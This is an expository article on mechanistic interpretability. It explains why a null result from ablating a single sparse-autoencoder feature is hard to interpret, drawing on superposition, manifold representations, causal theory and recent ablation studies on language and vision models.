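# Sparse features or collective geometry: what a null result from feature ablation does and does not show

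## Features, ablation and where a pattern could be carried

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network computes by studying its internal numbers. One of its standard experiments is feature ablation. A researcher picks a component of the network's internal state that seems to represent something, such as a day of the week, deletes that component, and lets the network continue running. A large change in the output is good evidence that the network was using the component. A null result, meaning a change too small to distinguish from zero, is harder to interpret because quite different internal arrangements can produce it.

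*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows the difficulty in a network that classifies images of aircraft. The experiment selected eight features from the network's internal state and suppressed each one separately in the fifty images that activated it most strongly, once only at the spot in the image where the feature was strongest and once across the whole image. None of the predictions changed in either version.

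Something in the network still carried the information. Working out what it might have been requires knowing what a feature is and exactly what an ablation deletes.

### Activations, directions and superposition

At each layer, a network computes a vector of numbers called the activation, written h in this section. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each position in the sequence has its own activation at each layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the network first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. Each later layer computes an output from the running vector, called the residual stream, and adds that output back to it. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the embedding plus everything the earlier layers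 have added. Attention layers move information between positions, while MLP layers work on one position at a time.

Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can delete a contribution by subtracting it. The stream's individual coordinates have no special meaning, because rotating the whole space along with the weights that connect the layers to it would produce the same model. Inspecting the vector's entries one by one is therefore not a promising way to find its meaningful parts.

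Researchers usually start by assuming that concepts correspond to directions in this space, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. In the best-known example, from word embeddings, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". If two concepts with directions w_1 and w_2 are present at strengths x_1 and x_2, the activation contains x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2.

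A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs to represent far more concepts than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to store five concepts of varying importance in only two dimensions. When the concepts were present most of the time, the trained network kept the two most important on perpendicular axes and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Storing more concepts than there are dimensions is called superposition. The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so superposition scales well to larger spaces.

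Concepts stored along overlapping directions interfere with one another. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a concept present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) along each of its two neighbours. It registers at about −0.81 along the other two directions, but a network can discard these negative values with a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats a stored concept as useful only to the extent that its value can be read back despite the interference. Because the directions overlap, ablating a concept by subtracting along its direction also shifts the reading along every direction not perpendicular to it.

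Features can overlap because they are tightly packed or because the computation uses the relationship between them. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these two reasons. "Marine biology" and "abstract algebra" may share dimensions merely because they almost never come up together, while the days of the week may share dimensions because their order matters to the computation. The paper's stylised example places rock, paper and scissors at the corners of a triangle in one plane, and heads and tails at opposite ends of a separate axis. A list of the five vectors includes every concept but leaves out their arrangement, which may be what the computation depends on.

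### What a sparse autoencoder produces

Researchers do not know a network's directions in advance, so they fit a dictionary of them. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small separate network trained to rewrite each activation as a weighted sum of a few dictionary directions. An encoder computes the strengths z, and a decoder adds up the directions:

z = ReLU(W h + b_enc)

h = Σ_i z_i d_i + b + e

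Here d_i is the decoder direction of feature i, usually scaled to length 1, and z_i is its activation strength, which the ReLU keeps from going negative. The vectors b_enc and b are constant offsets. The last term, e, is the reconstruction error, the part of h that the SAE does not reproduce. Training makes e small while penalising the use of many features at once. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) writes the quantity to be minimised as the squared length of e plus λR(z), where R grows with the number or size of the nonzero strengths and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

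In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used dictionaries with 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions, and the error term, e, still held between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that a significant part of such error can be predicted from the activation itself, so it is not just noise. A pattern could therefore sit partly in e, where no feature covers it.

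An SAE feature is a direction in a fitted dictionary. It is also a "true" feature if the network itself uses that direction as a unit, but the fit does not establish whether the network does so.

### The ablation formula and the size of an effect

To ablate feature i, a researcher encodes the activation, sets z_i to zero, decodes, and adds the original error back. Every term except one cancels, which leaves

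h′ = h − z_i d_i.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) writes ablation in this form, as an edit to the activation. Where the feature is inactive, z_i is zero and ablation changes nothing. Where it is active, the activation moves by exactly z_i, so ablating a weakly active feature changes little. Every other feature stays in place, along with whatever the SAE left in e.

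Leaving out the last step and running the network on the decoded vector alone would mix the effect of losing the feature with the effect of replacing h by an imperfect copy. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, avoid this by adding the error back in some experiments and comparing the ablated reconstruction with the intact reconstruction in others. Both comparisons isolate the shift −z_i d_i, but they start from different points, and a nonlinear network can respond differently to the same shift at each point. Another variant sets z_i to its average over a dataset instead of to zero, which removes what the feature contributes about the particular input but keeps its usual level.

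An effect is the value of a metric after the intervention minus its value before. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and computes probabilities from these scores. The most direct metrics are one such score or the difference between two. For the input "The teacher", Marks and colleagues use the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". An ablation that raises this metric moves the model towards the wrong verb.

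Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is much coarser. Suppose the right answer leads its only rival by 3 logits and an ablation cuts the lead to 2. The probability of the right answer falls from about 95% to 88%, but accuracy does not change. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does change, because it compares the whole output distribution before the ablation, P, with the distribution afterwards, P′, by summing P(t) log(P(t)/P′(t)) over all tokens t. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and is about 0.03 in this example. But it also reflects changes unrelated to the behaviour under study.

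Some studies measure where an ablation changes the output rather than how large the change is. In *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, Miyanishi and Morimura (2026) ablate small networks that solve Sudoku puzzles and sort each effect by whether it falls along a row, along a column, within a box or elsewhere. Ablating a feature could change the output a good deal without concentrating the change in any of these places. A null result for selectivity therefore doesn't show that the network can still solve the puzzle.

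Each of these numbers needs a baseline, because deleting almost anything from an activation has some effect. Hoang and colleagues compared each targeted ablation with twenty control ablations, each removing the same number of other features that activate about as often and as strongly. An effect no larger than that of such matched random controls also counts as a null result, even if it is clearly above zero.

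### What could carry the pattern

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) describes language models whose activations for the seven days of the week lie in calendar order around a circle. Suppose a model answers questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, and a researcher ablates, one at a time, the SAE features that respond to Monday.

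The simplest possibility is that one feature carries the information. In that case, the model stores "Monday" along a single direction and later layers depend on it. Ablating that direction should then make the model answer incorrectly, provided the dictionary contains the feature.

Several features might instead carry the same information, so that when an experimenter removes one, later layers can still recover "Monday" from the others. Each feature can therefore look unnecessary when removed alone.

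The carrier could instead be a geometric structure, either a subspace, such as a plane, or a manifold, meaning a curved, low-dimensional shape on which the activations for a concept lie. On a circle, each day is an angle θ, and the relevant part of the activation is r(cos θ · u + sin θ · v), where u and v are perpendicular directions and r is the radius. The combination of u and v encodes the day, and neither direction stands for a day by itself. Bhalla and colleagues treat the ordinary single-direction concept as a special case in which the manifold is a straight ray.

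Engels and colleagues offer a way to tell whether such a shape is a single unit or several simpler things plotted together. They call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude could be an example of independent parts, and a set of dog breeds, of which only one applies at a time, an example of parts that never co-occur. Points spread evenly around a circle meet neither condition, because knowing the horizontal coordinate narrows the vertical one to two values, and no straight line contains more than a small fraction of the points. The circle lies in a plane, so it is compatible with a linear account of representation in the broad sense, but it does not reduce to one direction.

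Researchers dispute whether the weekday ring is continuous in this way. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, argue that it behaves more like seven separate states arranged in a circle. A circular arrangement therefore need not mean that every point along it represents something.

A subspace can also carry a pattern without containing a curve. The paper *Talking Heads* describes how transformer layers communicate through small subspaces of the residual stream, which earlier layers write to and later layers read from.

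These possibilities can be hard to tell apart in an SAE's output, since the dictionary consists of single directions whatever the network is doing. The dictionary may represent a circle with a small fixed group of features that together span its plane, with features that each cover one patch of the circle (tiling), or with a mixture of the two. In every case the researcher sees a group of related features, which can look much like a redundant set. The difference is in how the rest of the network uses them. The test may also have been too weak to distinguish these possibilities, because the ablation was too small, the metric was too coarse, or the dictionary lacked the relevant direction.

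### A channel is not a code

Evidence that the network is sensitive to a disturbance also does not show which of these carriers it uses. When a sizeable disturbance in one place changes the result in another, this shows that a route, or perturbation channel, connects the two places. It does not reveal the code, which is the form in which information travels along that route.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* separates two parts of attention. The attention pattern determines which positions information moves between, and a separate pair of weight matrices determines which part of the vector a head reads at the source and how it writes the result at the destination. If disturbing position v changes the outcome at position u, information must be able to travel along some path from v to u, but the heads along that path could be reading one direction, several redundant directions,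 or a position on a circle.

Adding random noise reveals especially little about the code. Miyanishi and Morimura add Gaussian noise to the whole activation vector at one cell of the puzzle. In 512 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of only about 0.04 (1/√512) with any given direction, but it has some component along nearly all of them. The noise therefore disturbs a single-direction code, a redundant set and a circle alike.

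A researcher may also find the opposite mismatch, a clear circle in the activations that encodes information but that no later layer uses.

### How the tests differ

In all the experiments discussed here, the experimenter shifts an activation and observes the effect. The experiments differ in how the activation is shifted and in what the experimenter has to know beforehand.

| Test | New activation | What the experimenter must choose |
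|---|---|---|
| Single-feature ablation | h − z_i d_i | One SAE feature |
| Joint ablation | h − Σ z_i d_i, summed over a set S | The set S of features |
| Steering along a manifold | h + γ(θ′) − γ(θ) | A fitted curve γ, a start θ and an end θ′ |
| Finite perturbation | h + σε | A size σ and a direction ε, often random |

Both kinds of ablation depend on the dictionary, and neither can remove anything in the error term. If a manifold carries the pattern, deleting one feature tends to push the activation off the manifold rather than to another meaningful point on it, as Bhalla and colleagues point out. Joint ablation can remove a whole redundant set, but only if the researcher has found all of its members.

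Steering keeps the activation on the shape, or at least on the experimenter's estimate of it. Gupta and colleagues average the activations for each weekday, fit a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, and move around it in equal steps. At points on and around the curve, they also measure the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of a later activation with respect to the earlier one. Its overall size indicates how strongly the network would respond to an infinitesimal push at that point. This response may be weak at Monday even if the full step to Tuesday has a strong effect, particularly if Monday sits on an activation plateau, a region where small disturbances barely affect later layers.

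The same gap affects gradient-based estimates of ablation effects, which researchers often use because ablating tens of thousands of features separately takes a lot of computation. The gradient is the slope of the metric m at the current activation, and the estimate for a single feature is −z_i (∇m · d_i). This is exact only if the metric changes linearly from h to h′. On a plateau the slope is close to zero, so the estimate is too, even when removing the full z_i d_i would move the activation off the plateau. Marks and colleagues reduce the problem by averaging the slope at ten points between the original value and the replacement, which requires more computation.

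## What removing one part can reveal in principle

Researchers ablate a feature to find out what the output would have been without it. Courts apply much the same test when they decide whether an injury would have happened but for the defendant's act. Philosophers have long known that this "but-for" test misses some causes, even when the investigator knows everything about the system and measures it exactly. Ablation therefore misses some causes too, even with a perfect dictionary of features.

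### Necessity, sufficiency and contribution

A part is necessary for an output if the output fails without it, and sufficient if supplying the part produces the output. To test necessity, an experimenter takes the part out of an intact run and measures the loss. To test sufficiency, the experimenter starts from a run without the behaviour, puts the part in and measures the gain. For features that are simply on or off, and an output f, the two measurements for feature i are

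loss = f(all features) − f(all except i)

gain = f(i alone) − f(no features).

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, define the same two quantities for runs on two contrasting prompts. To measure necessity, they give a component the value it takes on the other prompt and record how much of the behaviour disappears. To measure sufficiency, they put the component's original value into a run on the other prompt and record how much of the behaviour returns.

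Both measurements come in degrees, and researchers often use "necessary" and "sufficient" loosely. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) calls a set of features necessary if suppressing it worsens a model's reasoning and sufficient if activating it improves the reasoning. The paper warns that neither word, used this way, has its strict logical meaning.

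A part's contribution is the share of the output it accounts for. If the output is a plain sum of the parts, contribution, loss and gain are equal. If the parts interact, the three can differ, and dividing the output among the parts requires a rule. A common choice is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. A part's Shapley value is the amount by which switching it on raises the output, averaged over all possible orders of switching the parts on one at a time. The shares add up to the total effect, and interchangeable parts get equal shares. Ghorbani and Zou's Neuron Shapley, an ablation method covered in the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), applies this idea to neurons by setting them to zero.

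### Causes that the but-for test misses

The philosopher David Lewis developed the best-known counterfactual theory of causation in 1973. On his account, an event causally depends on an earlier one if the later event would not have occurred without the earlier one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Lewis held that this dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary.

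This can happen through overdetermination, in which several causes are present and each is enough to produce the effect. If two rocks hit a bottle at the same moment, and either would have broken it alone, the bottle would still have broken without one of them.

The other is preemption, in which one cause operates and keeps a backup from doing so. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later, so neither throw counts as a cause under the but-for test.

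Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research inherits both problems from the counterfactual method. Suppose either of two neurons can push a third close to its maximum activation. When both are active, ablating one has little effect because the other keeps the third near its maximum, so a search that tests one neuron at a time finds neither. This can happen even if the two neurons respond to different things, such as geographical terms and political terms, and both help to predict the name of a country. Measuring effects on a continuous scale does not solve this, because each ablation still has a small effect, and researchers usually treat effects below a threshold as absent.

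Mueller concedes that when the paper appeared, nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He also concedes that the effects of similar components usually add up, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect. Researchers had already documented cases of preemption, in which backup components take over after an ablation (self-repair).

Mueller expects a single ablation to find the preempting component and miss only its backup. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, uses the Suzy example to show that the test can miss the preempting cause too. Who is right about a given network depends on how good the backup is. Ablating the primary component causes no measurable loss if the backup replaces it perfectly; otherwise there is some loss to measure, though it may be misleadingly small.

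It can help to measure an effect earlier than the final output. Removing Suzy's throw removes her rock from the air. But Mueller also warns against chaining such local effects. A hiker ducks because a boulder is rolling towards him, and survives because he ducked, but he would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, a feature can change a later activation without changing the output.

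Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, fix the but-for test by applying it under changed circumstances. An event counts as a cause if the outcome depends on it under some contingency, provided that the contingency alone would not change the outcome or the process leading to it. In their example, two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest. If either match is enough to burn the forest down, the fire depends on the first match when the second stays unlit, so the first match is a cause, and so is the second by the same argument. If the fire needs both matches, each passes the ordinary but-for test.

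Halpern's later version is stricter, letting the investigator freeze other variables only at the values they actually had. It still counts Suzy's throw as a cause. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, so when the investigator holds that fact fixed and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle survives. Vaidyanathan and colleagues do the equivalent in language models by freezing downstream components at their original values, so that they cannot take over when something else is patched. Freezing does not help with the two arsonists, because the other match really was burning. In that case the stricter definition counts the two matches together as the cause and each match as only a part of it. An experimenter can therefore expose a preempting component by holding its backups fixed, but in an overdetermined system the backups are already active, so a removal test has to take out several parts at once.

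### Eight features and a cap

Suppose eight features are active on some input, and each contributes 0.25 to their sum, s. The output is min(1, s), which rises with s up to a cap of 1. Here s is 2, twice the amount required to reach the cap, so the output is 1.

Removing one feature lowers s to 1.75 and leaves the output at 1. Removing two, three or four features lowers s to 1.5, 1.25 or 1, and the output stays at 1. The fifth removal is the first to change the output, lowering it to 0.75. The sixth, seventh and eighth lower it to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.

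The gradient is also zero, because the output is flat around s = 2. Averaging the slope over several points between s = 2 and s = 1.75 still gives zero. But if all eight features shrink towards zero together, the slope is 0 for the first half of the way and 1 for the second. The average slope is then 0.5, so the estimated effect of each feature is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.

A finite perturbation that lowers s by 1.5 takes it to 0.5 and halves the output. Removing six features has exactly the same effect, and lowering s by only 0.25 would have produced a null result, so the perturbation succeeded because it was larger than the single-feature ablations. The output depends entirely on the features, and the system contains no curve or surface. But an experimenter who saw eight null ablations, a null gradient and a strong response to the perturbation might wrongly conclude that the output depends on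 some collective structure instead of the features.

Unlike single ablation, the Shapley value divides the total effect among the features. The eight features are interchangeable and the total effect is 1, so each gets 0.125. Averaging each feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be switched on gives the same answer, because the first four switched on each raise the output by 0.25, the last four add nothing, and any given feature has an even chance of being among the first four.

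The causal definitions agree that every feature matters. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, each feature is a cause of the full output because the output depends on it once four of the others are removed. Under Halpern's stricter version, any five features together form a cause. There are 56 such sets, and every feature belongs to some of them. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) mentions another tradition, which defines a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set. Any four features are sufficient for the full output, and each of the four is necessary for that set to be sufficient.

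*Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, uses contingencies to define a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that cause. In an election won 11–0, five voters must switch sides before any single vote becomes decisive, so each voter has responsibility 1/6. By the same formula, each of the eight features has responsibility 1/5 for the output being 1. Each has responsibility 1/8 for the output being above zero, since the other seven features would all have to be removed first.

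The result also depends on the input. On an input that activates only four of these features, s is exactly 1, and removing any one of them cuts the output to 0.75. The same feature is therefore necessary on one input and unnecessary on another, and an average over many inputs would mix the two cases.

### The opposite case

If the output for the same eight features is instead max(0, s − 1.75), it stays at zero until s passes 1.75. At s = 2 the output is 0.25. Removing any one feature lowers s to 1.75 and the output to zero. Each ablation therefore causes a loss of 0.25, and the eight losses add up to 2, eight times the original output.

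Supplying any one of these features alone yields no output, and neither does supplying any seven of the eight. A researcher who tested only one feature, by removing it, might therefore report that it carries the entire output. The Shapley calculation gives each feature an eighth of 0.25, or about 0.03, because only the last feature switched on raises the output.

| Quantity | Cap: min(1, s) | Threshold: max(0, s − 1.75) |
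|---|---|---|
| Intact output | 1 | 0.25 |
| Loss from removing one feature | 0 | 0.25 |
| Sum of the eight single losses | 0 | 2 |
| Loss from removing five features | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Loss from removing all eight | 1 | 0.25 |
| Gain from supplying one feature alone | 0.25 | 0 |
| Gradient at s = 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Loss from lowering s by 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value of each feature | 0.125 | 0.03125 |
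| Responsibility of each feature for the intact output | 1/5 | 1 |

The losses from removing features one at a time understate the features' joint importance under the cap and overstate it under the threshold. The Shapley value avoids both errors, but it gives each feature one eighth of the total in either case, so it does not distinguish a redundant group from one in which every member is indispensable. Computing it exactly for eight features that are not known to be interchangeable also requires running all 256 combinations, and each additional feature doubles that number.

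*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same contrast with logic gates. An OR gate needs only one of its inputs, an AND gate needs all of them, and what the paper calls an ADDER gate sums them. The researchers show that removing parts and restoring them both reveal every ADDER input. Removal also reveals every AND input but can miss OR inputs, while restoration reveals every OR input but can miss AND inputs. Gradient-style estimates based on removal miss all OR inputs. The threshold example behaves like an AND gate, and the capped example behaves like an ADDER gate below the cap and an OR gate above it.

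Removing features one at a time, and keeping out each one whose removal seems to make no difference, recovers only part of a redundant group. In the capped example, this procedure would discard the first four features tested, after which removing any of the remaining four would make a difference. Which four remained, out of 70 possible sets, would depend only on the order of testing.

Mueller recommends testing in both directions, by ablating active components and injecting activity into inactive ones. That would find all eight features in either example, but it can miss them if the output has a threshold as well as a cap, as in max(0, min(1, s) − 0.5). The intact output is 0.5, and removing one feature doesn't change it. Supplying one feature alone gives an output of 0, because 0.25 is below the threshold. Every feature therefore fails both tests, even though the output depends entirely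 on these features. Each feature, like each voter in the 11–0 election, is neither necessary nor sufficient on its own. Dyrkolbotn (2017) identifies such factors as a central difficulty in explaining complex events in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*.

Replacing a part's value can also give a different result from removing it. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, constructs a network in which the two tests give different results for every component. Several components add to a score whose sign determines which of two branches the network follows. On the input under test, each component adds −0.5 and the score, including a constant, is −1. On a second input, which should take the other branch, each component adds 1. Copying one component's value from the second input raises the score by 1.5, to 0.5,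 so the network switches branches. Removing the component raises the score by only 0.5, to −0.5, so the network stays on the original branch.

Removal measures how much the component adds on this input, while replacement measures how much that amount differs between the two inputs. Khemais proves that neither quantity limits the other. No component compensates for another in this construction, so a strong replacement effect alongside a null ablation does not prove self-repair. The choice of replacement also matters in trained networks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that setting neurons to zero and giving the same neurons values from other inputs produce results that disagree completely.

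### What follows from a single null

If removing one feature leaves the output unchanged, that feature is not necessary for this output under the conditions tested. Those conditions include the inputs, the measure, the rest of the network, and what the experimenter put in the feature's place. In the examples, a feature that is unnecessary when eight are active can be necessary when four are, and a component the network can do without may still reverse a decision when it takes another value.

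A null result from removing one feature counts against the idea that the feature carries the pattern alone, provided the feature was strongly active and the measurement had enough statistical power to detect a loss. Null results for all eight features rule out each one as the sole carrier.

Several stronger conclusions do not follow:

- That no features are involved. In the capped example eight features account for the whole output, and all eight single ablations are null.
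- That the group is dispensable. "Removing any one changes nothing" is a different claim from "removing all of them changes nothing", and only a joint ablation can test the second.
- That the network has several redundant features of its own. The sum s could be the activation's position along one direction that a later layer reads, with eight SAE features each covering a quarter of a unit of it. The network would then have one "true" feature, which the dictionary has split into eight, and every number in the table would be the same.
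- That the code is geometric. A null result for one feature fits a geometric code, but it fits the capped sum equally well.
- That the code is not geometric. Suppose the seven weekdays lie evenly around a circle, about 51 degrees apart, and a later layer picks the nearest day. An ablation that turns the activation by 20 degrees leaves Monday nearest, so accuracy does not change even though the circle carries all the information.
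- That the network does not use the concept. *Position* (2026), which argues that interpretability papers should disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims, lists two that this conclusion would require: that the SAE has recovered the network's own features, and that ablation removes everything the network represents about the concept.

Even a joint ablation can mislead if the group is too small. An experimenter who removed four of the eight features would still see no effect, and this second null result would seem to confirm the first.

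## Removing one sparse feature at a time

Researchers usually find a small effect when they remove a single SAE feature from a trained network. Whether they report the result as positive or null depends heavily on what they measure and which dictionary the feature comes from.

### Features for a single word

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, searched 3.9 million SAE features from six language models for features that respond to one token and its variants, such as "Manhattan" or "triangle". These features are a good test case because it is clear which output to measure. For the ablations, they chose features whose decoder direction lies close to the model's embedding of the token. They subtracted each feature wherever it was active, recorded the change in the token's logit, and did the same with control features of similar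 activation strength. The main tests covered 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE. In 178 of those layers, removing single-token features lowered the token's logit significantly more than removing the controls did, after correcting for the number of tests.

Most of these effects are tiny. The median drop was 0.37 logits in Llama-3.1-8B, but between 0.002 and 0.03 in the other six combinations. A drop of 0.0024, the median for one set of Gemma-2-2B features, lowers the odds of the token by about a quarter of one percent. Such a drop can be statistically significant because the study pools many features and the controls had almost no effect. The effect also varied with the kind of word. Removal changed the logit by more than 0.1 for 58% of the features for numbers but only 13% of those for ordinary nouns, so someone who ablated a single noun feature would probably have reported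 a null result.

Part of the effect may come from how the researchers chose the features. Removing a direction close to a token's embedding could lower that token's logit regardless of what the feature does in the network. In layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, removing single-token features lowered the token's logit by 1.9 on average, and removing the other features whose alignment with the embedding was most similar lowered it by 1.3.

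Another result from the same study seems to suggest that single features are dispensable. With LlamaScope, a public set of SAEs for Llama models, the token's rank among all possible tokens stays within twice its earlier value for 96–98% of features. With GemmaScope, a similar set for Gemma models, the figure is 62–71% on the two Gemma 2 models. Cho and colleagues call this recovery and attribute it to other features that compensate for the missing one. But they compute the rank with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate activation, and they do so at the ablated layer, before any later layer could compensate. The high figure means that the rest of the activation still promotes the token about as much as before, relative to other tokens. It is a poor guide to the final output, since Llama-3.1-8B had 97.7% recovery but also the largest median loss of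 any combination. The criterion is also loose, because a token that fell from rank 3,000 to rank 5,000 would count as recovered.

The researchers attribute the gap between LlamaScope and GemmaScope to the SAE family. However, they tested LlamaScope on two models for which they had no other SAEs, so the models could also explain the gap. Comparisons within one model avoid this problem, and they show that the dictionary matters. In layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, removing the feature for "al" (as in "et al.") causes a drop of 0.38 logits with a GemmaScope dictionary and 2.72 with a BatchTopK dictionary, which another group trained. In layer 1 of the same model, the researchers tried TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest features on each input. The mean drop was 0.152 logits with k = 25 and 0.036 with k = 100. The drop probably shrinks because each feature holds less of the activation when four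 times as many share it, although SAEs with another activation function, JumpReLU, showed no such trend.

### One ablation, several verdicts

The same ablation can affect one measure and have no effect on another. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports that suppressing a single French-specific feature in Gemma 3 suppressed the model's production of French but left intact its comprehension of French and its performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning. An experimenter who tested only comprehension would have called the feature unnecessary. The paper concludes that producing and understanding French rely on separate mechanisms, and that the intervention changes the model's output but not its knowledge. A more cautious conclusion is that this feature is necessary for production but not for comprehension, which other features or layers may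 support.

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tested GPT-2 small on prompts of the form "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". For each of 16 names, an SAE trained on the last position at layer 9 had a feature that was strongly active when that name was the right answer and much weaker when it was the wrong one. Ablating one of the ten most selective features cut the right name's lead by 0.67 logits on average when the feature's own name was the answer, and had almost no effect on other prompts. The lead was about 3.7 logits before ablation, so a loss of this size rarely changes the answer.

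Munigety then removed the top fifteen features together. The average lead fell from 3.71 to 3.33 logits and the model still answered 98.4% of the prompts correctly, which Munigety takes as evidence of redundant pathways. The design does not really test for redundancy, because the ten most selective features belong to ten different names. On any one prompt, removing all ten takes out at most one feature for the right answer. If each prompt lost only the effect of its own name's feature, the average drop would be about 10/16 × 0.67 = 0.42 logits, close to the measured drop of 0.39 for the ten. The joint ablation therefore behaves like a single-feature ablation averaged over prompts. A test of redundancy would have to remove several features for the same name.

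Ablation also changed the aircraft classifier's logits, although no single ablation changed a prediction. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, suppressing a feature across the whole image lowered the correct class's logit by 0.098 on average, and by 0.237 for a feature that responds to Boeing 747s. Suppressing random features lowered it by 0.000, but this is a weak control because most of the 8,192 features in the sparse dictionary are probably inactive on any given image.

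Blurring the image around the spot where a feature was strongest had a much larger effect. It lowered the logit by 4.5 and changed 22% of predictions, compared with 1.1 logits and 4.5% for a random region. Blurring is less precise than removing one feature, since it disturbs every feature in the region and produces an unusual image. But a loss of 4.5 logits left most predictions unchanged, so a loss of 0.1 was unlikely to change any.

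Where the ablation was made in the network also helps explain the result. The experiment edited the last activation before the classifier averages over a grid of 49 image positions and computes its scores. An edit at one position therefore reaches the output at a forty-ninth of its strength, and suppressing a feature only at its strongest position lowered the score by just 0.007 logits. Almost no computation follows the edit, so later layers could do little to compensate for the loss (self-repair). The simplest interpretation is that many features each add a little to the score.

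### A direction missing from the dictionary

Subtracting z_i d_i removes a "true" feature of the network only if d_i is that feature's direction. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how often this holds, using artificial activations with known features. They built the activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active at a time. They trained four kinds of SAE on these activations, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

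When some true features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200. Real activations are not sums of random directions, so these percentages do not apply to language models. But they show that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well without containing most of the features that produced them. An experimenter looking for a rare concept would then ablate the feature closest to it, and might well find no effect.

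For a real network, nobody has a list of true features to compare with. One check that doesn't rely on the dictionary is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects the concept from the activation, and remove the probe's direction. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using a Gemma model that judged factual statements "True" or "False" under an instruction to answer deceptively. Removing the direction of a truth probe flipped 18.1% of the answers, while removing the 16 SAE features whose directions lay closest to it flipped only 6.8%. A gap like this means the feature ablation missed something, either because the dictionary lacks it or because the researchers chose the wrong features.

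A positive result does not prove that the dictionary contains the network's own features either. Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real language-model activations with some components fixed at random values or held close to them. On a benchmark of precise edits to a model's behaviour, these restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and fully trained ones 0.72. Repeating an ablation with a restricted dictionary shows whether the ablation's effect depends on anything the SAE learned.

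### A feature that never fires

Ablating a feature that stays inactive on the test inputs always gives a null result. This can easily happen because researchers often match a feature to a concept by its decoder direction, but the encoder, which has separate weights, determines whether the feature fires.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) examined the problem in a toy network that stored 22 known features well in eight dimensions. For each one, Bal found the SAE feature with the closest decoder direction and presented 500 inputs containing only the known feature. In a deliberately degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 matched features (77%) never fired, compared with 2 (9%) in a well-trained one.

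The 77% is easy to misread because most of the 17 silent features were poor matches. Only one met the usual standard for a match, a cosine of at least 0.9. When Bal repeated the experiment with a fully deterministic procedure, 18 matches in the degraded SAE met the standard, and three of those (17%) never fired. The good SAE again had two silent features out of 22. In a published SAE for GPT-2 small, Bal used a looser standard and found one silent feature among seven matches.

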